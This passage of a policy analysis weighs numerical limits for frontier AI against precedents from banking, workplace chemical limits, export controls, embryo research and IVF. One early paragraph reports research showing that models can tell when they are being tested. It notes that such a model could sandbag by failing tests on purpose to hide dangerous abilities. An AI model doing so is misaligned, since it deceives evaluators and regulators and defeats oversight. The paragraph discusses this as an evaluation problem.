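Testing the finished model captures gains from every source, including reinforcement learning and distillation. But a test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR estimates how long a software task each model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

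The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. If a law had capped models at 24 hours, nobody could have told whether Opus 4.6 was legal. Adding harder tasks would help for a while, but a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to write and to test on people. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

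Epoch AI's index combines many tests, which reduces its dependence on any one of them, but the combined score is still imprecise. Google's November 2025 model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. With a cap of 155, chance would again have determined whether the model was over the limit, unless the rule stated which end of the interval counted.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts of tests and of real use. They scored models and human judges by how often they would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, reached 0.83, and the human judges reached 0.92. A model that knows it is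 being tested could hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, but a cap on test scores would rely on low scores to clear models.

Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, as Kaplan proposes, is harder still, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. A legal limit on acceleration would need a figure that a company could challenge in court, and the court would probably have to hear much of the evidence in private.

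### The defence of rough measures

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker's evidence included small new models that outperformed large older ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which did better than Falcon 180B. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, more than five times as much. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and using an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

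The events of 2026 support much of this critique, but defenders of thresholds never claimed that compute measures risk precisely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why they still prefer to regulate compute rather than data or algorithms. Training runs need large buildings that use a lot of power and that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. A rough measure is enough for defenders such as Heim and Koessler, who would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

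A filter must miss few dangerous models, though, because nobody examines the ones it misses. Anthropic's disclosure concerns such misses. McCandlish said that relying on a 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

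Other specialists would raise the European threshold rather than lower it. Ansari cites a study by Erben and colleagues that recommends moving it from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The two recommendations address different ways a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, better algorithms let capable models stay below it. Moving the threshold can correct one of these errors only by making the other worse. A second criterion, such as Anthropic's tests of revenue and research spending, eases this conflict.

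According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have also all relied on developers to report the count themselves, with no independent technical means of checking it. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy in data centres that cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators that disguise the work.

### Simple and complex limits for banks

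Bank regulators have compared how a crude limit and a sophisticated one performed in a real disaster. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The simplest safety measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets, so it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. A risk-weighted ratio multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk before adding up the assets. The first international agreement, Basel I of 1988, prescribed a few fixed weights. Basel II, in 2004, let large banks estimate risks with their own models.

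Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. Both have a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. One bank's model gives its assets an average weight of 50 per cent and the other's gives 25 per cent:

4 / (100 × 0.50) = 8 per cent

4 / (100 × 0.25) = 16 per cent

The second bank looks twice as safe. It may really hold safer assets, or it may have an optimistic model.

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the two ratios across about 100 large banks from around the world, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio before the financial crisis distinguished banks that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived, at the 1 per cent level of statistical significance, but the risk-weighted ratio did not distinguish them significantly.

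Haldane and Madouros blamed complexity. A large bank's models had thousands of parameters or more, which the bank had to estimate from a short and mostly calm history. In their second test, on American banks, elaborate statistical models fit past failures better than simple ones but predicted new failures less accurately when there were few examples to learn from. AI regulators have even fewer examples, since no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe.

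Banks also had an incentive to understate their risk. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, 2014) studied 115 banks in 21 countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once regulators approved a bank's own models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) found that German banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The banks charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests they knew the true risk. AI developers have a similar incentive if their own evaluations determine how much they must spend on safeguards.

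Later work has qualified the case for the simple ratio, which rests on evidence from very large banks in one crisis. Most countries did not regulate leverage before 2008, so few banks had any reason to manipulate the ratio. Once the ratio is binding, a bank can satisfy it while replacing safe assets with risky ones that earn more. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (2017), by Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang, found that European banks did take somewhat more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset the added risk.

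In *The More the Merrier?* (2021), Marcus Buckmann and colleagues went back to the pre-crisis figures to see which rules would have identified most of the banks that later failed. A combination of the leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding raised fewer false alarms than any of the three alone, with each limit set less strictly than it would be alone. This result favours Kaplan's set of measurements over a single one.

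The current international standard, Basel III, also combines measures. Banks must keep a leverage ratio of at least 3 per cent and meet risk-weighted requirements. A bank may not use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the regulators' standard weights would give. An AI law could set a similar floor by letting developers' test results add to the duties triggered by the compute count but remove only a limited share of them. The EU AI Act has no such floor, because a developer that rebuts the presumption of systemic risk escapes all the extra duties.

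## How quickly each kind of limit can be changed

When a limit no longer matches the danger, someone has to revise it in time. Supporters of expert guidance expect professional bodies to do this faster than legislatures or regulators, while some supporters of statutory limits see slowness as a protection. Limits on workplace chemicals, computer exports, genetic engineering and embryo research have existed long enough to test both views. In three of these fields, law and expert guidance either applied to the same activity or were competing options for governing it. In the fourth, computer exports, Congress and the president shared control of a single numerical limit.

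### Workplace chemicals

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Its permissible exposure limits are legal caps on how much of a chemical may be in the air workers breathe, usually averaged over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private professional body, publishes recommended caps for many of the same chemicals, but these are not legally binding on their own.

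OSHA's and ACGIH's lists started out very similar. Congress created OSHA in 1970 and let it issue its first standards without public hearings or comment, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). Most of the values in the tables OSHA published in August 1971 came from ACGIH's 1968 list, according to *Senco Products, Inc.*, a decision of OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA. The government got several hundred legal limits within months by borrowing from experts.

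OSHA's exposure limits have proved much harder to change than ACGIH's. Each year, ACGIH publishes its proposed changes, invites comments, and then issues a new edition of its list. OSHA has to hold hearings if people ask for them, and must be ready to defend its evidence in court. In the 18 years to 1989, OSHA issued separate standards for only 24 substances.

In January 1989, OSHA tried to catch up in one step with a rule covering 428 substances. The rule relied on newer ACGIH values, according to *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* in H2O's online legal casebook. It lowered 212 existing limits, created 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA, 1993).

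Various industries and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged the rule in court. Companies thought particular limits were too strict, and the union thought the bulk procedure had produced limits that were too weak. On 7 July 1992, the federal appeals court threw out the whole rule. The Supreme Court had decided in a 1980 case about benzene that OSHA must show a significant risk to workers before it tightens a limit. The appeals court required OSHA to show this for each substance, along with evidence that each affected industry could comply. It dismissed much of OSHA's reasoning as "mere conclusory statements" (Eleventh Circuit, 1992).

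Margaret Seminario, the AFL-CIO's safety director, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have let the uncontested limits stand. On 22 March 1993, OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. Most of those limits were 25 years old by then.

The table gives OSHA's limits, the values it tried to introduce in 1989, and ACGIH's recommendations, in parts per million averaged over a working day.

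| Substance | OSHA's legal limit | OSHA's 1989 rule | ACGIH's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetonitrile | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Carbon monoxide | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Toluene | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| n-Hexane | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 4 | 1 |

An employer may therefore expose workers to n-hexane, a solvent that can damage the nerves of the hands and feet, at ten times the limit ACGIH recommends. OSHA's head, David Michaels, told journalists in 2013 that many of the agency's old limits did not protect workers sufficiently, according to EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't*. OSHA put its limits online beside the stricter ones in its *Annotated PELs Tables*. But its inspectors would keep enforcing the old limits and would not cite companies for ignoring the newer ones, as ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills* reported.

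In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, calculated that OSHA took more than seven years on average to set a standard, and 19 years in the slowest case. OSHA asked the public for more efficient ways to control exposures in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). A year later, 95 per cent of its limits still dated from 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015).

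In 1974, the US government's research institute recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre for silica dust, which scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016, by which time ACGIH had already lowered its own to 25 micrograms. OSHA estimated that the new rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, thousands of people died because of the 42-year delay.

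ACGIH's revisions protected only workers whose employers chose to follow them. In a survey of readers of the trade magazine ISHN, 85 per cent of safety staff used OSHA's limits and 35 per cent used ACGIH's, according to ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*. About a quarter used their company's own limits, which were nearly always stricter than OSHA's.

The experts are not always faster. ACGIH recommended the same limit for beryllium, a metal that causes an incurable lung disease, from the 1950s until 2009. OSHA can also set a stricter limit than ACGIH when it completes its procedure. In 1997 it lowered its limit for the paint stripper methylene chloride from 500 parts per million to 25, half of ACGIH's value at the time.

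An AI regulator would find OSHA's burden of proof harder to meet than OSHA does. Toxicologists can count sick workers and dose laboratory animals, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe from which a court could infer a significant risk. Legislators who expect a law's numerical limits to change would need to specify how much evidence a revision requires.

### Industry's part in the experts' numbers

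Faster revision is worth less if the regulated companies influence the result. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem examined the records behind ACGIH's limits. Unpublished communications from companies were important evidence for 104 substances and the only evidence for 15 of those. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies and mostly failed to get them. They also found that Dow and DuPont employees, serving as consultants to the committee, had primary responsibility for the limits on chemicals their own companies made.

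For *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport looked up the studies of human exposure that ACGIH had cited in 1976. Most of the studies in which people had breathed concentrations at or below the recommended value found ill effects, and only 11 found none. The values matched the concentrations measured in factories much better than they matched the rate of illness. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many values reflected what industry thought it could achieve.

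ACGIH published a rebuttal in 1990. It maintains that it considers only health, not cost, when setting its values, and that they are guidelines for trained hygienists, not fine lines between safe and dangerous air. It has also adopted conflict-of-interest rules. Its later record gives it some support, since expert bodies lowered more limits than they raised when they revised them, according to an exhibit posted by OSHA (2019). Companies have also stopped treating ACGIH as an ally. Trade groups representing solvent makers and mining companies sued it over its values in 2004, and ACGIH won in 2008.

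The evidence of company influence is strongest for the older values, the ones OSHA wrote into law in 1971. If companies had pushed a number too high, ACGIH could correct it by issuing a new list. OSHA's copy became very hard to change, so inflated limits stayed in law for decades after the experts had revised theirs.

### Computer exports

The limits on computer exports changed much faster. In the 1990s, the US government required companies to get a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China and Russia. Presidents raised this threshold repeatedly.

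Congress wrote a limit of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) into its defence act for the 1998 fiscal year, which became law in November 1997. Anyone who wanted to sell a faster computer to any of about 50 countries of concern had to notify the government first. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows that any of five senior officials could then object within ten days and force the seller to apply for a licence.

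The president could change the figure only after sending Congress a report on the availability of similar computers abroad, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new figure took effect after a 180-day wait, which Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000.

The table shows the speed above which sales to any buyer in countries such as China needed a licence. Until August 2000, a lower threshold applied to military buyers.

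| Date | Licence threshold for civilian buyers |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The threshold rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The increases were hard to avoid. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the threshold had stayed at the original 2,000, exporters would have had to notify the Commerce Department about ordinary office machines.

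The 180-day waiting period made the notification threshold lag behind the licence threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), companies could sell computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS to China without a licence from October 2000, but they had to notify the government about any above 12,500 MTOPS until the waiting period ended in late February 2001. By then, President Clinton had already raised the licence threshold again, to 85,000 MTOPS.

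GAO repeatedly criticised the reasoning behind these changes. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford study, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's July 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of assessing how military use of the newly freed computers would affect national security. The president's two reports in 2000 had similar gaps. Every increase still took effect, because Congress had required the president to give reasons but had not given anyone the power to reject inadequate ones.

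The last change to the threshold had the same defects. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that auditors could not determine why officials chose 0.75 weighted teraflops. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, buyers in countries like China could get 28 of them with no licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that the technology changed too fast for anyone to list every military use, which the law required. GAO answered that the administration had never asked Congress to relax the requirement.

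Officials took much longer to replace MTOPS as the measure than to change the threshold. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explained how buyers could get round the limit. Engineers had linked many ordinary computers into systems that ran at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time, using parts that needed no licence. GAO recommended a panel of experts to look for alternatives. The Commerce Department disagreed at first, but it convened the panel in 2004 and adopted a new formula in 2006.

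The statute was even harder to remove. In January 2001, Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the act, and in 2017 President Trump was still delegating his duties under it.

It is hard to tell whether the rapid increases did any harm, and GAO complained that nobody had tried to find out. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe an American computer found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997, but the distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence, so a lower threshold would not have prevented the sale.

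### Genetic engineering

In the 1970s, biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers paused the riskiest experiments in 1974, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the rest. The guidelines applied to scientists funded by the NIH, who could lose their grants for breaking them, but not to companies.

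The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. They also prohibited growing more than about 10 litres of bacteria carrying genes known to make harmful products, because larger volumes are more likely to leak. NIH's advisory committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate it, and Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend federal rules to companies. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence weakened the case for them. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ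 that could cause an epidemic.

NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. Researchers then gathered more evidence by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments and turned the 10-litre cap into a threshold, which scientists may exceed if a local safety committee approves the work beforehand. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria, which manufacturers grow in tanks far larger than 10 litres.

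Flexible guidance worked well here. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause, wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done countless such experiments without a reported incident. A statute passed in 1977 might have kept strict containment in force for years after it was no longer needed. But the people who revised the guidelines came largely from the profession that wanted them loosened, and the evidence happened to support loosening them, so the episode doesn't show how quickly NIH would have tightened the rules if the mice had fallen ill.

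### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's limit on embryo research has not changed in 36 years. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak. The streak is the first trace of the body's main axis, and an embryo can no longer split into twins after it forms. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

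Warnock admitted that a number slightly different from 14 days would have done as well for the limit on human embryo research, as long as people could check it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14". The committee was seeking a compromise between people who objected to all embryo research and people who wanted as much as possible, and it could not have settled where to set the limit by experiment.

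For the first 26 years of the two-week limit on embryo research, researchers could not keep embryos alive long enough to exceed it. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Bristows' *Human embryo research* dates the ability to go beyond two weeks from that year.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines influence many countries, changed its guidance within five years. Its 2016 guidelines had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 it began allowing longer experiments after strict review, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Embryonen künstlich hergestellt*. It also recommended consulting the public before governments changed their rules. The revision had no direct effect in Britain, because the Act still applied. It mattered more in countries such as the United States, where no federal law sets a 14-day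 limit and scientists rely on guidance.

In late 2024, Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended changing the law to extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Scientists know little about development in the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. After about 28 days, they can study tissue that women have donated after abortions. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledged that some people who accept the present limit would like to see more research within it before it is extended.

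The government has not acted on the recommendation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the limit with help from a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and planned to report in autumn 2026. The council's *Public dialogue* page, updated on 3 December, still treats the future of the limit as an open question.

There is reasonable evidence that the fixed limit helped to keep public trust. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of embryo research in 2001 and allowed embryos that combine human and animal material in 2008, but it kept the 14-day limit both times. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports a similar decision by the Dutch Senate, which voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, while keeping a 14-day maximum and a ban on implanting them.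 With a majority of only three votes, the bill would probably have failed if it had also changed the limit.

But the HFEA also licenses and inspects every British laboratory that works on human embryos, and the public may trust the inspectors as much as the fixed limit. Nobody has compared Britain with an otherwise similar country that has inspectors but no fixed limit.

Britain's embryo law is also out of date in places. Scientists can now use stem cells to make models that closely resemble embryos, and the Act does not cover them. Two British organisations, Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust, introduced a voluntary code in 2024 to fill this gap. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts that it will be enough if the models come to resemble real embryos more closely. It wants Parliament to ban anyone from implanting the models, but warns against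 stretching the existing law to cover them. Australia treated such models legally as embryos, which effectively stopped the research.

### Slowness, stability and AI

The silica limit and the 14-day limit on embryo research both went unchanged for decades. Researchers had evidence that exposure within the silica limit was killing people, and every year of delay added to the deaths. The 14-day limit settled a moral disagreement, which new data could reopen but not resolve. Keeping it may have prevented scientists from gaining knowledge since 2016 that could have helped future patients, though nobody can yet estimate the value of that knowledge. Stability is more valuable when a limit is a compromise between opposing views than when it is an estimate of risk.

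A compute cap would mostly be an estimate of risk. Few voters know what 10^26 operations means, so they would have little reason to trust a government more for leaving the number unchanged. Amodei's proposed waiting period is more like the 14-day limit, because everyone understands how long 60 days is. It would also stay useful longer than a compute cap, since a fixed wait delays more research as AI speeds up a company's work.

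The table compares the time that some of these changes took with the pace of AI. The last column assumes, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months:

fall in required compute = 2^(months / 8)

| Change | Time taken | Fall in required compute over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for a new export level, after October 2000 | 60 days | 1.2-fold |
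| Waiting period for a new export level, original | 180 days | 1.7-fold |
| NIH's first relaxation of its guidelines | 2.5 years | 13-fold |
| ISSCR's removal of the 14-day prohibition | 5 years | 180-fold |
| New measure for computers, after GAO's recommendation | 5 years and 2 months | about 215-fold |
| An average OSHA standard | over 7 years | over 1,400-fold |

The rows for longer periods are only illustrative, because the rate could change a great deal in seven years. But even the shorter periods pose difficulties for both statutory limits and expert guidance. METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that models could complete grew 180-fold between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. NIH, often cited as a model of flexible expert guidance, needed most of that time for one revision. ACGIH updates its list faster, every year, but an AI developer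 can release several models in that time.

Only presidents moved faster, raising the export threshold three times in the 12 months to January 2001 by skipping much of the analysis Congress had asked for. An AI agency that revised a limit every few months would also be under pressure to skip analysis. European institutions have three to six months in which to object to a new compute threshold, and that period would take up much of the time between revisions.

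Whether a change loosens or tightens a limit may matter more than the type of institution making it. NIH, the ISSCR and the presidents all loosened their limits, as the people subject to those limits wanted. OSHA tried to tighten hundreds of limits at once and lost in court. ACGIH tightened many of its values, but employers were free to ignore them. A compute cap would need regular tightening as algorithms improved, and each reduction would take away something companies had been allowed to do the year before. One remedy is to write a schedule of reductions into the original law, so that the cap falls automatically unless the regulator finds good reason to stop it. Companies that wanted a higher limit would then have to produce evidence for it, and any delay would leave the stricter limit in force.

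## Whether limits without legal force are obeyed: fertility clinics and hospitals

Many American employers disregard ACGIH's chemical limits because they face no penalty for doing so. Professional bodies also issue numerical limits for doctors and hospitals, which have followed some much more closely than others. Fertility treatment, trainee doctors' hours and nurse staffing are useful comparisons because some countries or states passed laws on them while others relied on guidance.

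### Why fertility clinics transferred several embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising eggs in a laboratory and then transferring one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Suppose each embryo has the same chance p of implanting, independently of the others. If a doctor transfers n embryos:

chance of pregnancy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance of twins or more = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

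| Embryos transferred | Pregnancy, if p = 30% | Share of those pregnancies with twins or more | Pregnancy, if p = 50% | Share of those pregnancies with twins or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 18% | 75% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 33% | 88% | 57% |
| 4 | 76% | 46% | 94% | 73% |

Each extra embryo transferred adds less to the chance of pregnancy than the one before and makes twins or triplets more likely. Transferring several was reasonable when only 10 to 30 per cent of embryos implanted, the historical range given in *Single-embryo transfer reduces clinical pregnancy rates and live births in fresh IVF*. As laboratories improved and more embryos implanted, transferring the same number became more dangerous, so a safe limit had to fall over time, as a compute cap would.

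Much of the cost of a multiple birth falls on people outside the clinic. Twins and triplets often arrive early and need intensive care. A British study cited in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Impacted by Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies* put the health system's costs at £3,313 for a single birth, £9,122 for twins and £32,354 for triplets. Clinics also compete to publish the highest success rates. *The twin epidemic in infertility care* (Ombelet, 2016) lists this competition among the main reasons they transfer too many embryos. Another is the price of treatment, since patients who pay for each attempt want the best chance from it.

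Freezing lets a doctor transfer one embryo now and keep another for later, instead of transferring both at once. Progress Educational Trust reported on a Swedish trial of this approach, led by Christina Bergh. About 39 per cent of the women who received one fresh embryo and then, if necessary, one frozen embryo had a baby, compared with 43 per cent of those who received two at once. Multiple births made up less than 1 per cent of births in the first group and 33 per cent in the second.

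### Limits in Sweden, Belgium and Italy

Swedish clinics had already agreed with the National Board of Health and Welfare in the early 1990s, without a law, to transfer two embryos instead of three, according to *Temporal trends in multiple births after in vitro fertilisation*. From 1 January 2003, the board's regulations allowed only one "as a rule". This limit was binding, but non-binding advice accompanying it let doctors transfer two if they judged the risk of twins to be small. Both are reprinted in the board's *Ändring i föreskrifterna och allmänna råden (SOSFS 2002:13) om assisterad befruktning* (2005). The board moved the exception into the binding text in 2016. The rule leaves so much to doctors' judgement that Karolinska Institutet's *Double embryo transfer in assisted reproduction increased the risk of complications* (2022) calls it a "national recommendation".

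Clinics followed the limit even though it had no legal force. Per Olof Karlström and Christina Bergh reported in 2007 that single-embryo transfers had risen to roughly 70 per cent of all transfers and multiple births had fallen to about 5 per cent. The birth rate per transfer stayed at about 26 per cent.

Since 2003, Belgium's national health plan has paid for six cycles of IVF on the condition that strict limits on the number of embryos are followed, as *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* describes. A woman under 36 receives one embryo in her first funded cycle. Multiple pregnancies fell from about a quarter of IVF pregnancies to about a tenth. *Promoting the use of elective single embryo transfer in clinical practice* cites a Belgian study in which fewer women had given birth after two cycles under the policy than before it. After six cycles, 60 per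 cent had given birth under the policy, compared with 65 per cent before it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The policy therefore made some patients wait longer for a baby, and the study could not rule out a small permanent fall in the share who had one.

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 set a legal limit for a different purpose, which was to protect embryos. Doctors could create no more than three embryos in a cycle and had to transfer them all at once. A young woman with three healthy embryos therefore risked having triplets. If a woman's embryos were poor, she had to repeat the hormone treatment after every failure. The Constitutional Court struck down the limit in 2009, as Riezzo, Neri and colleagues (2016) recount in *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction*. According to *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004*, doctors must now decide case by case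 how many embryos to create.

In the European registry data, a limit's legal status predicts little by itself. The figures below, from *ART in Europe, 2019*, cover transfers of fresh embryos.

| Country | Rule on the number of embryos | Transfers with one embryo | Deliveries with twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | agreement among clinics, no law | 95.7% | not given |
| Belgium | condition of public funding | 72.5% | 5.7% |
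| Italy | legal limit until 2009, then case by case | 44.8% | 12.3% |
| Germany | legal cap of three | 34.4% | 18.1% |

Germany formally has the strictest enforcement of the four, because transferring more than three embryos in a cycle has been a crime there since 1991. But three is far too many for most patients today, so doctors can obey the law and still produce twins in almost a fifth of deliveries.

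From 2009 the HFEA, which also regulates Britain's fertility clinics, limited each clinic's multiple-birth rate as well as the number of embryos it could transfer. The maximum rate started at 24 per cent and fell in steps to 10 per cent, and clinics could decide how to meet it. Two clinics challenged the requirement in court, and in 2013 the HFEA agreed to drop it as a licence condition but kept 10 per cent as a target. The national rate kept falling, and by 2019 it was 6 per cent, down from about one birth in four in 2008. But most clinics had already changed their practices by the time the requirement lost its legal force.

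### American guidelines since 1998

The United States has never had a federal limit on the number of embryos transferred in IVF. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) and the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), to which most clinics belong, have issued joint guidelines since 1998.

Early embryo transfer guidelines helped prevent the worst outcomes. *Assisted reproductive technology practice patterns and the impact of embryo transfer guidelines* analysed more than 536,000 cycles between 1996 and 2003. The number of embryos per transfer fell every year, most steeply right after the guidelines appeared. The share of clinics that transferred two embryos to most women under 35 rose from 3.3 per cent to 49.9 per cent. Pregnancies with triplets or more became rarer, but the twin rate did not change, since two embryos are enough for twins.

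Doctors were much slower to accept a limit of one embryo. Keyhan, Acharya and colleagues (2016), in *How compliant are in vitro fertilization member clinics in following embryo transfer guidelines?*, examined 59,689 first IVF cycles from 2011 and 2012. Among women under 35 who received blastocysts (embryos grown for five or six days), 71 per cent of transfers exceeded the guideline. Of the resulting pregnancies, 48.3 per cent were multiple, compared with 2.8 per cent when doctors followed it.

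Patients' interests partly explain this. Among women aged 35 to 37, for whom the guideline then allowed two blastocysts, Keyhan and colleagues found a live birth rate of 50.4 per cent with two and 40.9 per cent with one. A patient who can afford only one attempt gives up almost ten percentage points in her chance of a live birth by accepting one embryo, and the benefit of avoiding twins may seem remote.

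A few years later, compliance was better but still poor. *Adherence to embryo transfer guidelines in favorable-prognosis patients aged less than 35* (Gingold, Fazzari and colleagues, 2022) found that 55 per cent of 28,311 fresh transfers between 2014 and 2016 followed the advice to use one embryo. Of the resulting births, 20 per cent were premature when doctors followed the advice, compared with 55 per cent when they did not.

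Most clinics then changed their practice. In 2022 they transferred a single embryo in 73.9 per cent of cycles, and almost 96 per cent of babies born through IVF were singletons, up from 80 per cent in 2015 (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2024). So the guidance eventually achieved most of what Sweden's rule had, about two decades after the first guideline and nine years after ASRM began clearly recommending one embryo for the most promising patients.

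### Separating the limit from money and technique

Clinics everywhere were improving while these rules took effect. Fast freezing (vitrification) helped more embryos survive storage, and genetic testing helped doctors choose the best one. ASRM's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021) cites a randomised trial in which transferring one embryo with normal chromosomes produced about as many pregnancies as transferring two untested ones. These advances made the American guideline easier to follow, regardless of how much force it had.

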